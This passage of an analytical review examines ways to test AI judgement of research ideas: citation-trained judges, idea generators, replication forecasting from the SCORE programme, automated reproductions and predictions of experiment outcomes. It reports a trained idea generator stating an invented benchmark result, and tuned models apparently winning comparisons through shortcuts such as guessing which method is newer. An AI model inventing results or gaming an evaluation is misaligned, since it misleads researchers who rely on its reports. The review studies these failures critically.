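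Ding and colleagues also had three people rate 300 papers for novelty, soundness and potential impact. Citation counts correlated with the average rating at 0.53, so they contain information about what readers value. But they would explain only 28% of the variation in ratings, which means there could still be a large winner's curse among the most cited papers.

### Training models to propose ideas

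Tong and colleagues next used the four-billion-parameter citation-trained judge to train an idea generator. For each of 4,000 highly cited papers from early 2025, the generator wrote titles and abstracts for eight follow-ups, and it was rewarded for those the judge most often preferred to the others.

GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro voted on whether the larger of two generators produced better ideas than its untrained version. The trained generator won 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% when the starting papers were newer than those used in training. A generator trained with an ordinary model as its judge, without any citation training, won 73.0% and 70.5% of the time, respectively. Roughly two-thirds of the improvement over an even split therefore came from training with any language model as the judge, and the rest came from citation training.

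Like the judge, the three voting models predicted which paper would have the higher citation count. Tong and colleagues defend this method by reporting that the majority vote was right on 84.4% of their citation pairs. Those pairs were finished papers, though, and an abstract for research nobody has done can claim almost any result. Without experiments, the votes show only that language models predict the ideas would be well cited.

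In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (September 2026), Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan tried to make this kind of training less circular. They criticise the earlier work for comparing papers with different goals, which lets a judge rely on popular topics or the way results are phrased. From 100,000 computer science papers, they extracted each paper's research goal and idea, leaving out the results. They sorted the papers into five levels by citations per year and used half of them to train a reward model that predicts the level. They trained and tested the idea generator on the other half, so it couldn't benefit from examples that the reward model had memorised.

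The reward model picked the right level 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing. This doesn't fully answer the paper's own criticism. Each goal comes with only one idea, so much of the reward model's accuracy could come from recognizing popular goals. Testing it on the goals alone would show how much. During the generator's training, all the competing ideas share a goal, so knowing which goals are popular would not help the reward model choose between them.

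In the final test, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 read a goal, the real paper's idea and a generated idea, then judged whether the generated idea was impactful compared with the real one. By majority vote, 30.66% of the original model's ideas and 51.66% of the trained generator's were. Using separate data, the real idea as a reference and different models as evaluators reduces the circularity. But the evaluators are still language models judging untested ideas, and they disagree widely, with GPT-4.1 approving 81.80% of the trained generator's ideas and GPT-5.1 only 19.90%.

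Kale and colleagues also report a score that weights each success from 1 to 5 by the citation level of the real paper. From their figures, the trained generator's successes had an average weight of about 1.5, compared with 2.9 for all the real papers. The generator therefore succeeded mostly against rarely cited ideas, which makes the 51.66% less impressive. The pattern is a good sign for the evaluators, since their verdicts seem to follow real citations to some extent, although they may simply have recognised the famous ideas.

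Such training can reward a proposal that includes an invented result. In one published example, the trained generator proposed a system for detecting fake faces and stated that it achieves "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", although nobody had built the system. The researchers attribute the evaluators' approval to the idea's detail and structure, so the invented result may not have affected the decision, but a human reviewer would have objected to it.

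### Comparing ideas with later papers

Another way to test ideas without running them is to see whether other researchers later published something similar. Jiang (2026) did this in *HINDSIGHT* with 200 machine-learning ideas from the language model Llama 3.3. For half, the model started from a specific paper and could search the literature up to June 2023. For the other half, it received only a topic name.

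Jiang then compared each idea with 27,589 papers from the next 30 months. A program turned every text into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a paper counted as a match if its similarity to the idea was at least 0.96 out of 1. Each paper p received a score

h(p) = 0.6 × ĉ(p) + 0.4 × v(p)

where ĉ(p) is the paper's citation count, rescaled so that the most cited paper gets 1 and the least cited gets 0, and v(p) is 1 for a paper at a leading conference and 0 otherwise. An idea receives the score of its best match, or zero if it has none.

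Ideas based on a literature search averaged 0.297, about 2.5 times the 0.119 average for ideas written without one. An AI judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the two groups almost identical overall ratings of 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. It also rated the ideas written without a search as more novel and likely to have more impact.

The conference term probably matters more than the formula suggests. A few papers have very high citation counts, so most others will score close to zero on citations after rescaling. The median score for the search-based ideas was 0.403, about what an idea gets for matching a barely cited paper at a leading conference, so the gap may reflect acceptance more than citations. Ideas written from a specific paper are also likely to read more like real abstracts, which would make matches more likely. The gap also varied with the similarity threshold, from 1.1-fold at 0.93 to 3.8-fold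 at 0.965.

Another problem is that Llama 3.3's training data runs to December 2023, six months into the period the model was supposed to predict. The data may therefore include some of the papers that later counted as matches. Jiang mistakenly describes this overlap as a safety margin. One success Jiang highlights is an idea that matched IP-Adapter, an image-generation method published in August 2023, during the overlap.

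Among the search-based ideas, the scores correlated at −0.29 with the AI judge's novelty ratings. Jiang concludes that language models overrate ideas that merely sound novel. Some examples support this, such as a broad proposal for a game-theoretic framework that the judge gave 8 out of 10 and that matched nothing. But the method would tend to produce a negative correlation even if the judge were right about novelty, because other people are less likely to publish a more unusual idea within 30 months. For the ideas written without a search, the correlation was weaker (−0.14) and not statistically significant.

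As in the IdeaTaste study, a good idea that nobody pursued does badly. Here it gets zero because the method has no later paper to look up. Jiang acknowledges this limitation and accepts it in order to measure whether ideas anticipate real research. A zero can mean that the idea was bad, that nobody thought of it or had the money to try it, or that the matching paper appeared too late or outside the ten topics. The IdeaTaste experts judged the unmatched proposals weakest, so ideas that get zero are probably worse on average. But those experts belong to the same research communities that chose what to pursue, and they may undervalue the same ideas.

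## Replication as the target

A paper can impress a committee and collect hundreds of citations even if its main claim is false. Replication tests the claim itself, because a second team examines the same question with new data. An AI reviewer can't do well on this target just by sharing other researchers' preferences. Much of the recent evidence comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme on the social and behavioural sciences that began in 2019 with funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency.

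### The SCORE replications

SCORE's organisers drew a random sample of 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, and made 1,500 of them eligible for replication. Every claim had to be a positive result supported by a statistical test. They then looked for research teams with the right skills and resources. Teams started work on 198 papers and finished 164. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports the replication results for 274 claims from those 164 papers.

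The teams used the original materials where they could get them. Independent reviewers, and an author of the original paper if one agreed, commented on each plan before the team registered it. The samples were large enough that a typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the size first reported.

Of the 274 claims, 151 (55.1%) replicated, meaning that the new result was statistically significant and showed the same pattern as the original. Some papers contributed several claims, and counting each paper once lowers the rate to 49.3%. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, so the share of variation in an outcome that a typical effect explained fell from about 6% to 1%. Part of this fall is the winner's curse, because SCORE chose only positive results and luck helps to produce those.

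The smaller effects also make the labels noisier than one would expect from the 99.6% figure. The median replication had a sample size of 545. If the true correlation is 0.10, a study of that size has only about a 65% chance of a significant result, and two such studies of the same true claim would get different labels 46% of the time.

A failed replication is weaker evidence than a successful one. In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) consider a result in experimental economics with a p-value of 0.05, which means that a result at least this strong would turn up 5% of the time if there were no effect. They put the probability that the true effect is close to zero at 16%. A successful replication of the same size lowers that probability from 16% to 2%, but a failed one raises it only to 21%. If an AI reviewer backs a claim that then fails to replicate,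 the reviewer may still have been right.

### Thirteen definitions of success

Statistical significance is only one way to decide whether a claim replicated. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the criterion. To see why, suppose an original study of 206 people finds a correlation of 0.25, and a replication with 545 people finds 0.10. These are SCORE's median sample sizes and correlations. The table shows how seven of the criteria judge this pair, with success rates calculated from the published counts.

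| A replication succeeds if | SCORE papers that succeeded | The example |
|---|---|---|
| Both studies combined give a significant effect (meta-analysis) | 74.8% | Succeeds |
| It can't rule out an effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting ("small telescopes") | 69.3% | Succeeds |
| The two estimates differ by no more than the sampling error of both studies allows | 51.2% | Succeeds, narrowly |
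| It finds a significant effect with the same pattern | 49.3% | Succeeds |
| Its estimate lies inside the original study's 95% confidence interval | 38.6% | Fails |
| Its data favour an effect over no effect by more than 10 to 1 (Bayes factor) | 35.5% | Fails |
| The original estimate lies inside the replication's 95% confidence interval | 28.6% | Fails |

The criteria measure different things. Meta-analysis makes it easier for a replication to succeed because it counts the original result, which was always positive, as part of the evidence. The criteria based on confidence intervals test whether the original study got the size of the effect right, so even a replication that finds a much stronger effect can fail. Significance also depends on the sample size the replicators choose. With 300 people instead of 545, the same correlation of 0.10 would no longer be significant.

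Across papers, the typical correlation between two criteria was 0.51. The replicators' own verdicts followed statistical significance almost exactly (0.98), so they added little information. The choice of criterion can affect an AI reviewer's score more than its skill does. A program that always predicted failure would be right about 71% of the time under the strictest criterion and 25% under the most generous. Testers should at least choose the criterion before they see any predictions.

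### How well people predicted the outcomes

SCORE also asked people to predict the results of the replications, in two projects. In Replication Markets, participants answered surveys and traded assets whose value depended on whether a claim replicated, and the organisers treated the market price as the probability that it would. In repliCATS, groups held structured discussions of each claim, and a formula combined their estimates.

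On their best measures, Replication Markets was 76% accurate and repliCATS 78%, but picking the best of several measures overstates the accuracy of both. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) reports a median accuracy of 73% for Replication Markets (range 68% to 76%) and 68% for repliCATS (range 59% to 78%). Both had a median AUC of 0.76. The figures come from only 37 replications, so the gap between 76% and 78% amounts to one claim predicted correctly. The New York Times (2026) reports that experts were right about three-quarters of the time on 132 replications, which makes the general level of accuracy more believable.

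It isn't clear how much of this accuracy requires understanding the research. Vu and Faridani predict replications from the original p-value alone. Let z be the true effect divided by the study's margin of random error (its standard error). The original study observes z plus noise, and a replication of the same size observes z plus fresh noise. The replication succeeds if it observes more than 1.96 in the original direction, which happens with probability Φ(z − 1.96), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Nobody knows z, so the forecast averages over the true effects that could lie behind the p-value:

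r(p) = E[Φ(z − 1.96) | p]

If a result with p = 0.05 had measured its effect exactly, a replication would have an expected z of 1.96 and a 50% chance of success. But many such results overestimate the true effect by chance. Using estimates of the spread of true effects in each field, Vu and Faridani put the chance of replication at 25% in experimental economics and as low as 10% in other fields. Publication bias doesn't change the forecast, because it affects how many results with a given p-value are published but not what share of them are real.

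On three earlier replication projects, this formula had a lower average squared error than prediction markets, even though the traders could read the papers and the formula uses no information about the research question or methods.

### How well machines predicted them

SCORE also funded three automated systems: Synthetic Markets, MACROSCORE and A+. The traders in a synthetic market are simple programs. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a market works.

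1. A program turns each paper into 41 numbers, such as its sample size, p-value and details of its authors and journal.
2. Each trader starts from one past replication. If that study replicated, the trader buys "will replicate" contracts for papers that resemble it, and if it failed, the trader buys "will not replicate" contracts.
3. The price of a "will replicate" contract moves with every purchase. The usual formula is 1 / (1 + e^(−d/b)), where d is the number of "will replicate" contracts sold minus the number of "will not replicate" contracts, and b controls how easily the price moves. With b = 100 and d = 50, the price is 0.62, which counts as a 62% chance of success.
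4. During training, traders that make money stay in the market and produce slightly altered copies of themselves.

*Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* (Rajtmajer and colleagues, 2026) lists the other techniques used in the three systems: models built on readable features of a paper, reasoning over a network of linked facts, and programs that analyse the structure of an argument. The systems modestly matched the spread of experts' judgements but failed to separate claims that replicated from those that did not. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that coordinated SCORE, concludes in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) that none of the three was consistently effective, and adds that earlier studies had made machine prediction look better.

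Newer systems have done somewhat better. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) invited teams to use any automated method, including language models. Teams received the text of each claim and statistics such as its p-value, and gave a probability that it would replicate. The organisers used the Brier score, the average of (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25.

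| Round | Claims | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate of the claims rated lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132, from SCORE | 0 of 10 | 4 points apart |
| 2 | 130, from SCORE | 15 of 15 | 33% and 78% |
| 3 | 41, from a project on health behaviour | 8 of 15 | 29% and 61% |

The lowest and highest groups are the bottom and top fifths of each team's ratings. The preprint *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that median accuracy rose from 51% to 63% between the first two rounds, and median AUC from 0.53 to 0.66. The Center for Open Science wants scores consistently below 0.20 before anyone relies on such forecasts.

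These rounds suggest one reason earlier machine results looked better. In the first round, teams trained on older replication projects and learned almost nothing that carried over to SCORE. They improved once they could train on SCORE outcomes, and got worse again when the claims came from a new project. A model tested on claims similar to its training examples can learn what distinguishes successes from failures in that project, such as a weak subfield, without learning much about replication in general. This explanation is only partial, because new teams joined in each round, the third round was small, and its claims replicated less often than the earlier ones. The Center for Open Science thinks this lower replication rate may have made the forecasts less accurate.

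There are other likely reasons. An early synthetic market scored only some of its test papers. It was very accurate on those, but that is little evidence of how it would have done on the rest. Rajtmajer and colleagues' systems also had few real outcomes to learn from and were designed to predict what experts would think, so they could learn the experts' mistakes too.

### Simulated participants and mixed markets

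Language models can also stand in for the participants in an experiment. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) took 14 text-based experiments that an earlier project had repeated with people. They had four models answer each set of questions 1,000 times and predicted that a claim would replicate if the simulated answers showed the original effect.

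Their best headline result was an F1 score of 77% for Mistral 7B, a small open model. That figure covers the 11 experiments in which the model gave usable answers, seven of which had replicated with people. The published numbers imply that the model was right about eight of the 11. A model that always answered "replicates" would have been right about seven and scored an F1 of 78%. The simulations were also sensitive to how randomly the models were set to answer. With less randomness, their answers barely varied, and one simulated effect reached a size of 21.6, whereas no human effect had exceeded 2. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but reports of how such well-known experiments turned out would also have had longer to enter their training data.

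Chakravorti and colleagues put people and trading programs in the same market. In April 2023, before SCORE published its outcomes, researchers from six fields traded on 30 SCORE claims, five per field, alongside programs trained on 402 past replications. For comparison, the programs also traded without people on all 30 claims, and people traded without the programs on 15.

They conclude that mixed markets generally match or beat markets of programs alone, but the results are less encouraging. The programs alone predicted success for every claim and were right about the 17 that replicated. Their average price was 0.67 for those claims and 0.66 for the rest, so the prices hardly distinguished the two groups. The mixed markets were right about 16. Their average error was slightly smaller (0.45 against 0.47), but answering 0.5 every time would have given an error of 0.50. On the 15 claims with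 all three kinds of market, the final prices were on the right side of 0.5 for nine claims with people alone, eight with programs alone and seven with both. None of these differences is large enough to mean much. Each program also had $500 to trade with and each person only $25, which may have limited how much the people's knowledge could move the price.

### Reproduction by language models

Reproduction is easier to automate than replication because the data already exist. It can catch a coding mistake or a misreported number, but a result that reproduces perfectly can still be a fluke of the original sample. The Center for Open Science reports that in SCORE, 74% of the 143 papers tested reproduced at least approximately and 54% precisely, and that only 24% of a sample of 600 papers had data available.

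*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the paper, the data and one claim from each of 180 SCORE studies. The model wrote and ran its own analysis five times per study, without seeing the original code. For 11 studies it never produced a usable effect size. On the rest, it reached the same conclusion as the original study 80% of the time. Its effect size was within 0.05 standard deviations of the original in only 24% of studies, and within 0.20 in 50%. GPT-5.5 and the open model GLM-5.1 did slightly better, coming within 0.05 in 34% and 31% of studies.

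For 82 studies that human analysts had also reanalysed, Claude reached the original conclusion in 95% and the humans in 83%. This doesn't show that Claude is the better analyst, because the original studies all supported their claims, and a program that always answered "supported" would have matched every one. The humans were also free to choose a different reasonable analysis, while Claude's instructions may have kept it closer to the paper's.

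Two details make the results harder to interpret. Removing the methods section did not change the share of close matches, so the model was probably choosing an analysis from the claim and the data instead of following the original one. Where the original data were missing, Holtdirk and colleagues supplied data from a replication, so some of these "reproductions" were reanalyses of replication data. The models may also have seen the papers in training, although a memory test and a check of their reasoning found no sign of copying.

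Carrying out a replication from start to finish is harder. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 39 claims that SCORE teams had already tried to replicate, 20 successfully and 19 unsuccessfully. The agents were good at planning and running the analysis but struggled to find new data, the step that separates a replication from a reproduction. The newest model tested was GPT-5.

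### The nearest equivalent in machine learning

Machine learning doesn't seem to have a counterpart to SCORE. Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks includes two that concern reproduction instead. PaperBench has AI agents rebuild the results of 20 papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference, and CORE-Bench has them rerun the code of 90 papers from computer science, biology and the social sciences. Both contain only papers that reproduce, so they can test an agent's engineering skill but not whether a reviewer can tell sound results from unsound ones.

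Researchers have little incentive to replicate published work. The New York Times describes how Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, repeated an AI study and could not match its results. A journal rejected her report because it lacked novelty.

### Cost and the studies left out

Replications need a lot of people and time. SCORE involved 865 researchers and took seven years, though that also covers its reproductions and forecasts. If each of 545 participants received $3, a single replication would cost about $1,600 before salaries. Chakravorti and colleagues paid each trader $40 plus whatever the trader held in one market, so if the traders roughly broke even, forecasting each claim cost around $440. Holtdirk and colleagues capped each run of their model at $5, or $25 for the five runs on a study. A journal could afford to run AI checks on every submission, but not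 replications.

The expense also determines which studies get a label. Only 11% of SCORE's eligible papers had a completed replication, and Tyner and colleagues say the selection depended mainly on what was feasible with the time and money available. Psychology made up 24% of the original sample but 35% of the papers with completed replications, while political science fell from 14% to 9%. Nobody knows whether the studies left out would have replicated at a higher or lower rate.

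For a test of research taste, this is a bigger problem than a slightly wrong average. A study that followed thousands of children for twenty years is much harder to repeat than a survey experiment, so an AI reviewer tested on replications would face few decisions about such long studies, where good judgement matters most because a mistake wastes so much. It would also see only published positive results. SCORE left out studies that found nothing, so its labels can't show whether a reviewer recognises a good question whose answer turned out to be no.

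### True but trivial claims

Replication is limited as a target mainly because it tests whether a claim is true, and a true claim may not be important. Suppose an AI reviewer has to judge 100 claims. Fifty are safe, such as that people carry umbrellas more often when they expect rain, and 90% of these replicate. The other fifty are surprising, and 30% replicate. A program that could only tell safe claims from surprising ones would predict that the safe ones replicate and the surprising ones fail. It would be correct on 80 of the 100 claims, which is better than the best figures for SCORE's human forecasters.

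Suppose that a surprising claim, if true, is worth ten times as much as a safe one. The average surprising claim is then worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, and the average safe claim 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A funder who used the program's forecasts to choose projects would pick the safe half, which is worth less on average.

Vu and Faridani's formula is a real example of the same problem. It predicts replications better than prediction markets of researchers do, but it lacks research taste, because it would give the same forecast for a cure for depression and a study of umbrellas if their p-values matched. Tyner and colleagues also point out that the best replication rate is unknown, since exploratory research should produce many false leads and an occasional large reward. They add that a claim can replicate and still be misinterpreted if both studies share a design flaw, so replication is an imperfect test even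 of truth.

The natural reply is that a reviewer that favors false results has no research taste. In the example, a claim's worth was its chance of being true multiplied by its importance if true, so importance hardly matters when that chance is close to zero. A reviewer that keeps favoring striking claims that fail to replicate will send people after effects that don't exist, and citations may never reveal the mistake. This seems right, and it is a good reason to include replication in any serious test. But replication doesn't measure how important a claim would be if true, so recognizing true claims is necessary for taste but not sufficient.

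The reply also fails to distinguish believing a claim from thinking it worth testing. A good reviewer could give a surprising hypothesis a 30% chance and still rank it first for testing. If the hypothesis fails, the reviewer made no mistake, provided that about 30% of such hypotheses succeed. Testers should therefore ask for the probability and the ranking separately, and use replications to score only the probability.

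A better-designed test could also avoid rewarding a preference for trivial claims. Experts would first rate how much each claim would matter if it were true, without knowing whether it had replicated. Testers would then pair claims that replicated with claims that failed, matching them so that both had similar ratings and p-values. Neither the program that spots safe claims nor Vu and Faridani's formula should do much better than chance on such pairs. SCORE has only 164 papers to draw from, so it could probably supply a few dozen pairs.

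## Predicting which idea won in recorded experiments

Most machine-learning papers include a table that compares several methods on the same tests. Testers can collect results from these tables instead of running the experiments themselves. They then give the AI reviewer descriptions of two methods, without the scores, and ask it to predict which did better.

### Pairs taken from the same paper

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built a test of this kind in five steps.

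1. They collected papers from leading conferences in language processing, machine learning, computer vision and robotics. A language model extracted each paper's goal, methods and scores.
2. The language model summarised each method without its results. For a baseline, an existing method that a paper uses for comparison, it worked from the paper that first proposed it, because authors often describe rival methods briefly and may not describe them fairly.
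3. They paired methods only within a paper, since two papers may use different settings or prepare their data differently.
4. They counted the method that did better on most of the benchmarks (standard tests) as the winner. They dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.
5. Every test pair had to include a method published after 1 June 2024, the training cutoff of GPT-4.1, their main model. Sixteen students then checked the test pairs against the papers. Over four rounds of spot checks, the share of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5%.

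The majority vote reduces label noise, but it doesn't account for the size of a win, so a method that is slightly better on two benchmarks and much worse on a third still wins.

Wen and colleagues tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and gave it a search tool limited to papers from before the cutoff. They counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the winning idea in both orders of the pair.

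| Test | Pairs | Tuned system | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | 1,585 | 77% | 75% to 79% |
| Language-processing pairs also given to experts | 45 | 64.4% | 50% to 77% |
| Ideas from 35 unpublished projects | 33 | 63.6% | 47% to 78% |

The range for the published methods is probably too narrow, because one paper can supply several pairs.

Twenty-five expert researchers, five for each of five topics, were compared with the system. Their majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29. If the experts' and the system's mistakes were unrelated, chance alone would produce a gap of this size about one time in seven, so the result is weaker than the "large margin" Wen and colleagues describe. However, the scoring was stricter for the system, since the experts answered each pair only once.

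The experts also agreed with one another little more than they would have by chance. Individual experts matched their group's majority 75% of the time, which Wen and colleagues liken to the agreement between conference reviewers. But each expert's own vote counts toward that majority, so even five people tossing coins would match their own group's majority 69% of the time. The experts seem to have learned very little about which method would win from the roughly nine minutes they spent on each pair.

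The unpublished ideas came from a study in which researchers carried out ideas written by people and by a language model. Nobody had posted them online, which rules out contamination. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with its baseline and dropped two ties. The system got 21 of the 33 pairs right, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. It would also help to know how many of the new ideas beat their baselines, because if 21 did, always picking the new idea would have scored the same.

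### Spotting the new method

Researchers rarely publish a method that loses to its baselines. A model could therefore do well on published pairs by identifying which method the paper proposed, without judging whether either would work. GPT-4.1's training data probably includes many of the baselines but not methods published after its cutoff, so an unfamiliar method is likely to be the new one.

Wen and colleagues argue against simple shortcuts by pointing out that the same tuning raised the older GPT-3.5 only from 45.0% to 53.7%. That makes an obvious cue such as length unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a familiarity cue, because GPT-3.5's training data ends in September 2021 and many of the baselines would have been new to it too.

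Their stress tests are more informative. They split the test pairs by whether the newer method won, the older one won, or the two came out within three months of each other. Always picking the newer method would get every pair right in the first group and every pair wrong in the second, but the system's accuracy barely differed across the groups. It slightly preferred longer descriptions. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing methods had little effect.

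The researchers also had a language model propose other features that the system might favour, such as mathematical complexity, and kept 289 of them. The system's accuracy averaged 81.3% when the winning idea had more of the feature and 68.5% when the losing idea did. Accuracy fell below 62% for 34 features, including some that describe more complex or specialised methods.

The recency test is good evidence that the system does more than compare dates, but it doesn't rule out a preference for the paper's own method. Some pairs consist of two baselines, and the older one can win. A system that picked the paper's own method whenever it appeared, and judged the other pairs by different means, might therefore pass the test.

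The 289 features also can't show whether a single shortcut explains the system's accuracy, because Wen and colleagues discarded any feature that pointed to the winner in more than 75% of pairs. Such a shortcut would have to point to the winner in at least 77% of pairs, so they would have discarded it. They acknowledge that the system may still rely on misleading features.

A more direct check would be to report the score of a program that always picks the paper's own method, then test the system only on pairs in which that method lost. *IdeaReward* (2026), which trains models to judge research ideas, uses a similar check to test whether its models simply preferred ideas written by people. The better idea in each test pair came from a language model, so always choosing the human idea would score 0%. The two trained models scored 71.6% and 76.7%.

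### The missing failures

Building such a test from papers is difficult because failed ideas rarely get published. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) examined research that uses machine learning to solve fluid equations. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 reported only positive results and the other 12 reported both positive and negative ones. *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) blames the shortage of published negative results on gatekeeping and incentives that push researchers toward positive findings. It mentions an online journal for negative results that has seen little activity in recent years.

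Suppose a laboratory tests ten new methods against a baseline, three beat it, and the laboratory publishes only those three results. An AI reviewer that always predicts the new method will win would be right about all three published comparisons but only three of the ten the laboratory ran. A high score on published comparisons therefore doesn't show that the reviewer could have helped the laboratory choose among the ten methods.

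Publication bias can also distort the results that are published. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (2024) discusses a pattern in which studies with more data report lower accuracy, although more data should not make a properly trained model worse. It attributes this to overfitting (learning accidents of the sample) and to journals favouring high accuracy, both of which matter most when samples are small. Weak baselines are another problem. Pairing methods within a paper, as Wen and colleagues do, keeps the conditions similar, but that paper's authors may have put more effort into tuning their own method, so the label may reflect tuning effort.

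### Leaderboards and newer models

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) assembled 11,488 pairs of methods from 724 public language-processing leaderboards, each of which ranks methods from many papers on one benchmark. They took each method's description from the paper that introduced it and left out the results. They kept pairs whose scores were about one, two or three standard deviations apart, so they could test close calls separately from easy ones.

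They then tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in several ways. The table shows the version trained to answer directly and the best version that writes out its reasoning first, again with order-swap scoring.

| Model | Leaderboard pairs (869) | Newer pairs from other fields (705) | Wen and colleagues' pairs (1,750) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untuned, with reasoning | 25.3% | 12.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, tuned to answer directly | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
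| Qwen3-8B, tuned to reason first | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5, untuned | 61.1% | 46.0% | Not reported |

These results make a well-known 2025 finding out of date. Wen and colleagues had concluded that untuned models did no better than guessing, because GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% even with the search tool. That conclusion was already debatable. A pair counts as correct only if the model is right in both orders, so a model that guesses separately in each order scores 25%. If GPT-4.1 had changed its answer with the order in 20% of pairs, for example, it would have been right on 65% of the others. GPT-5's 61.1% is above even the 50% expected from a model that guesses once per pair and keeps its answer in both orders.

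GPT-5 may have memorized some of the scores, though, because the leaderboards were public and Mule and colleagues split the main set by idea rather than by date. On newer pairs from fields such as speech synthesis, GPT-5 scored only 46.0%, and the small tuned models did about as well. Most of the tuned models' advantage over GPT-5 on the main set therefore seems specific to language processing or to the older leaderboards.

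Comparing methods across papers also changes the shortcut available to a model. Both methods may have been their authors' own proposals, but leaderboard scores rise over time, so the newer method tends to win. Nearly all the tuned models favoured newer methods on the easiest pairs. The version with the best score on Wen and colleagues' test, 67.5%, often explained its choice by calling a method "more recent", even when the descriptions included no dates. This suggests that guessing which method is newer could produce a good score on that test, although a model's stated reason may not be its real one.

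In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 18,438 pairs of machine-learning solutions. Language models picked the better solution 61.5% of the time after reading a verified analysis of the data.

### Records that keep the failures

Researchers can avoid publication bias by running many experiments themselves and keeping every result. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 experimental records this way from nine research environments. An environment is a fixed starting point, such as a small language model with a set training procedure, and each record describes a change to the environment and its effect. The experiments used about 172,000 hours on H100 chips.

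Claude Opus 5 read a description of each new change and predicted its effect. The researchers measured the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Across five environments, the correlation averaged 0.51 when the model had no past records and 0.77 when it could read records from the same environment. Records from other environments helped less, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate comparison of five pretraining environments.

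Access to experiment records seems to matter more here than the choice of model. In one environment, the weakest of 13 models with records (0.64) scored slightly higher than the strongest without them (0.62). Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, averaged 0.60 across the first five environments when given the same records, higher than Claude Opus 5 without them.

Ridge regression and a method that looks up the most similar past changes both did badly when the records came from other environments. In one case, the lookup method predicted that a variant of Muon, an algorithm for updating a model's weights, would improve results by 0.018 on the study's scale, because similar changes had helped elsewhere. But the new environment already used Muon, and the change made results worse by 0.036. Claude Opus 5, without any records, had predicted that it would make them worse by 0.035. An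 AI reviewer needs to recognise when an idea that worked elsewhere no longer adds anything.

The researchers also had Claude Opus 5 choose three of 16 changes to run. In one environment, the best of three random picks fell short of the best available change by 0.0132 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The shortfall was 0.0028 when Claude Opus 5 chose without records and 0.0007 when it had them. Rerunning the unchanged starting model with different random seeds gave scores with a standard deviation of 0.0054. Claude's choices were a real improvement over random ones, but with differences this small, the change that scored best among the 16 may have done so partly by chance.

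Even imperfect predictions can save computing time. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) had a language model choose which candidate solutions a research agent should run. The agent's average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the model could also run small pilot experiments. Both versions needed about 15 hours to match the score the agent reached in 24 hours without the model.

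### Predicting the size of an effect

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked models for numerical predictions, which show how much better one idea is expected to be, not just which is preferred. Three models proposed and carried out 288 changes to working solutions for eight past public machine-learning competitions on Kaggle. Five models then read the existing code, the proposed change and its implementation, and predicted the new score. The researchers could analyse 269 of the changes.

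| Model | Variation explained (R²) | Direction predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% |

Under a simple statistical model, choosing the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks highest would give, on average, about 70% of the best idea's gain over the average idea, which is useful. The direction figures are less impressive than they look. To get a mix of outcomes, Bansal and colleagues asked in half the cases for changes that should improve the score, and in the other half for plausible changes that should worsen it. The score moved in the requested direction about 74% of the time, so a model that could tell only which request had produced an idea would have predicted direction better than GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

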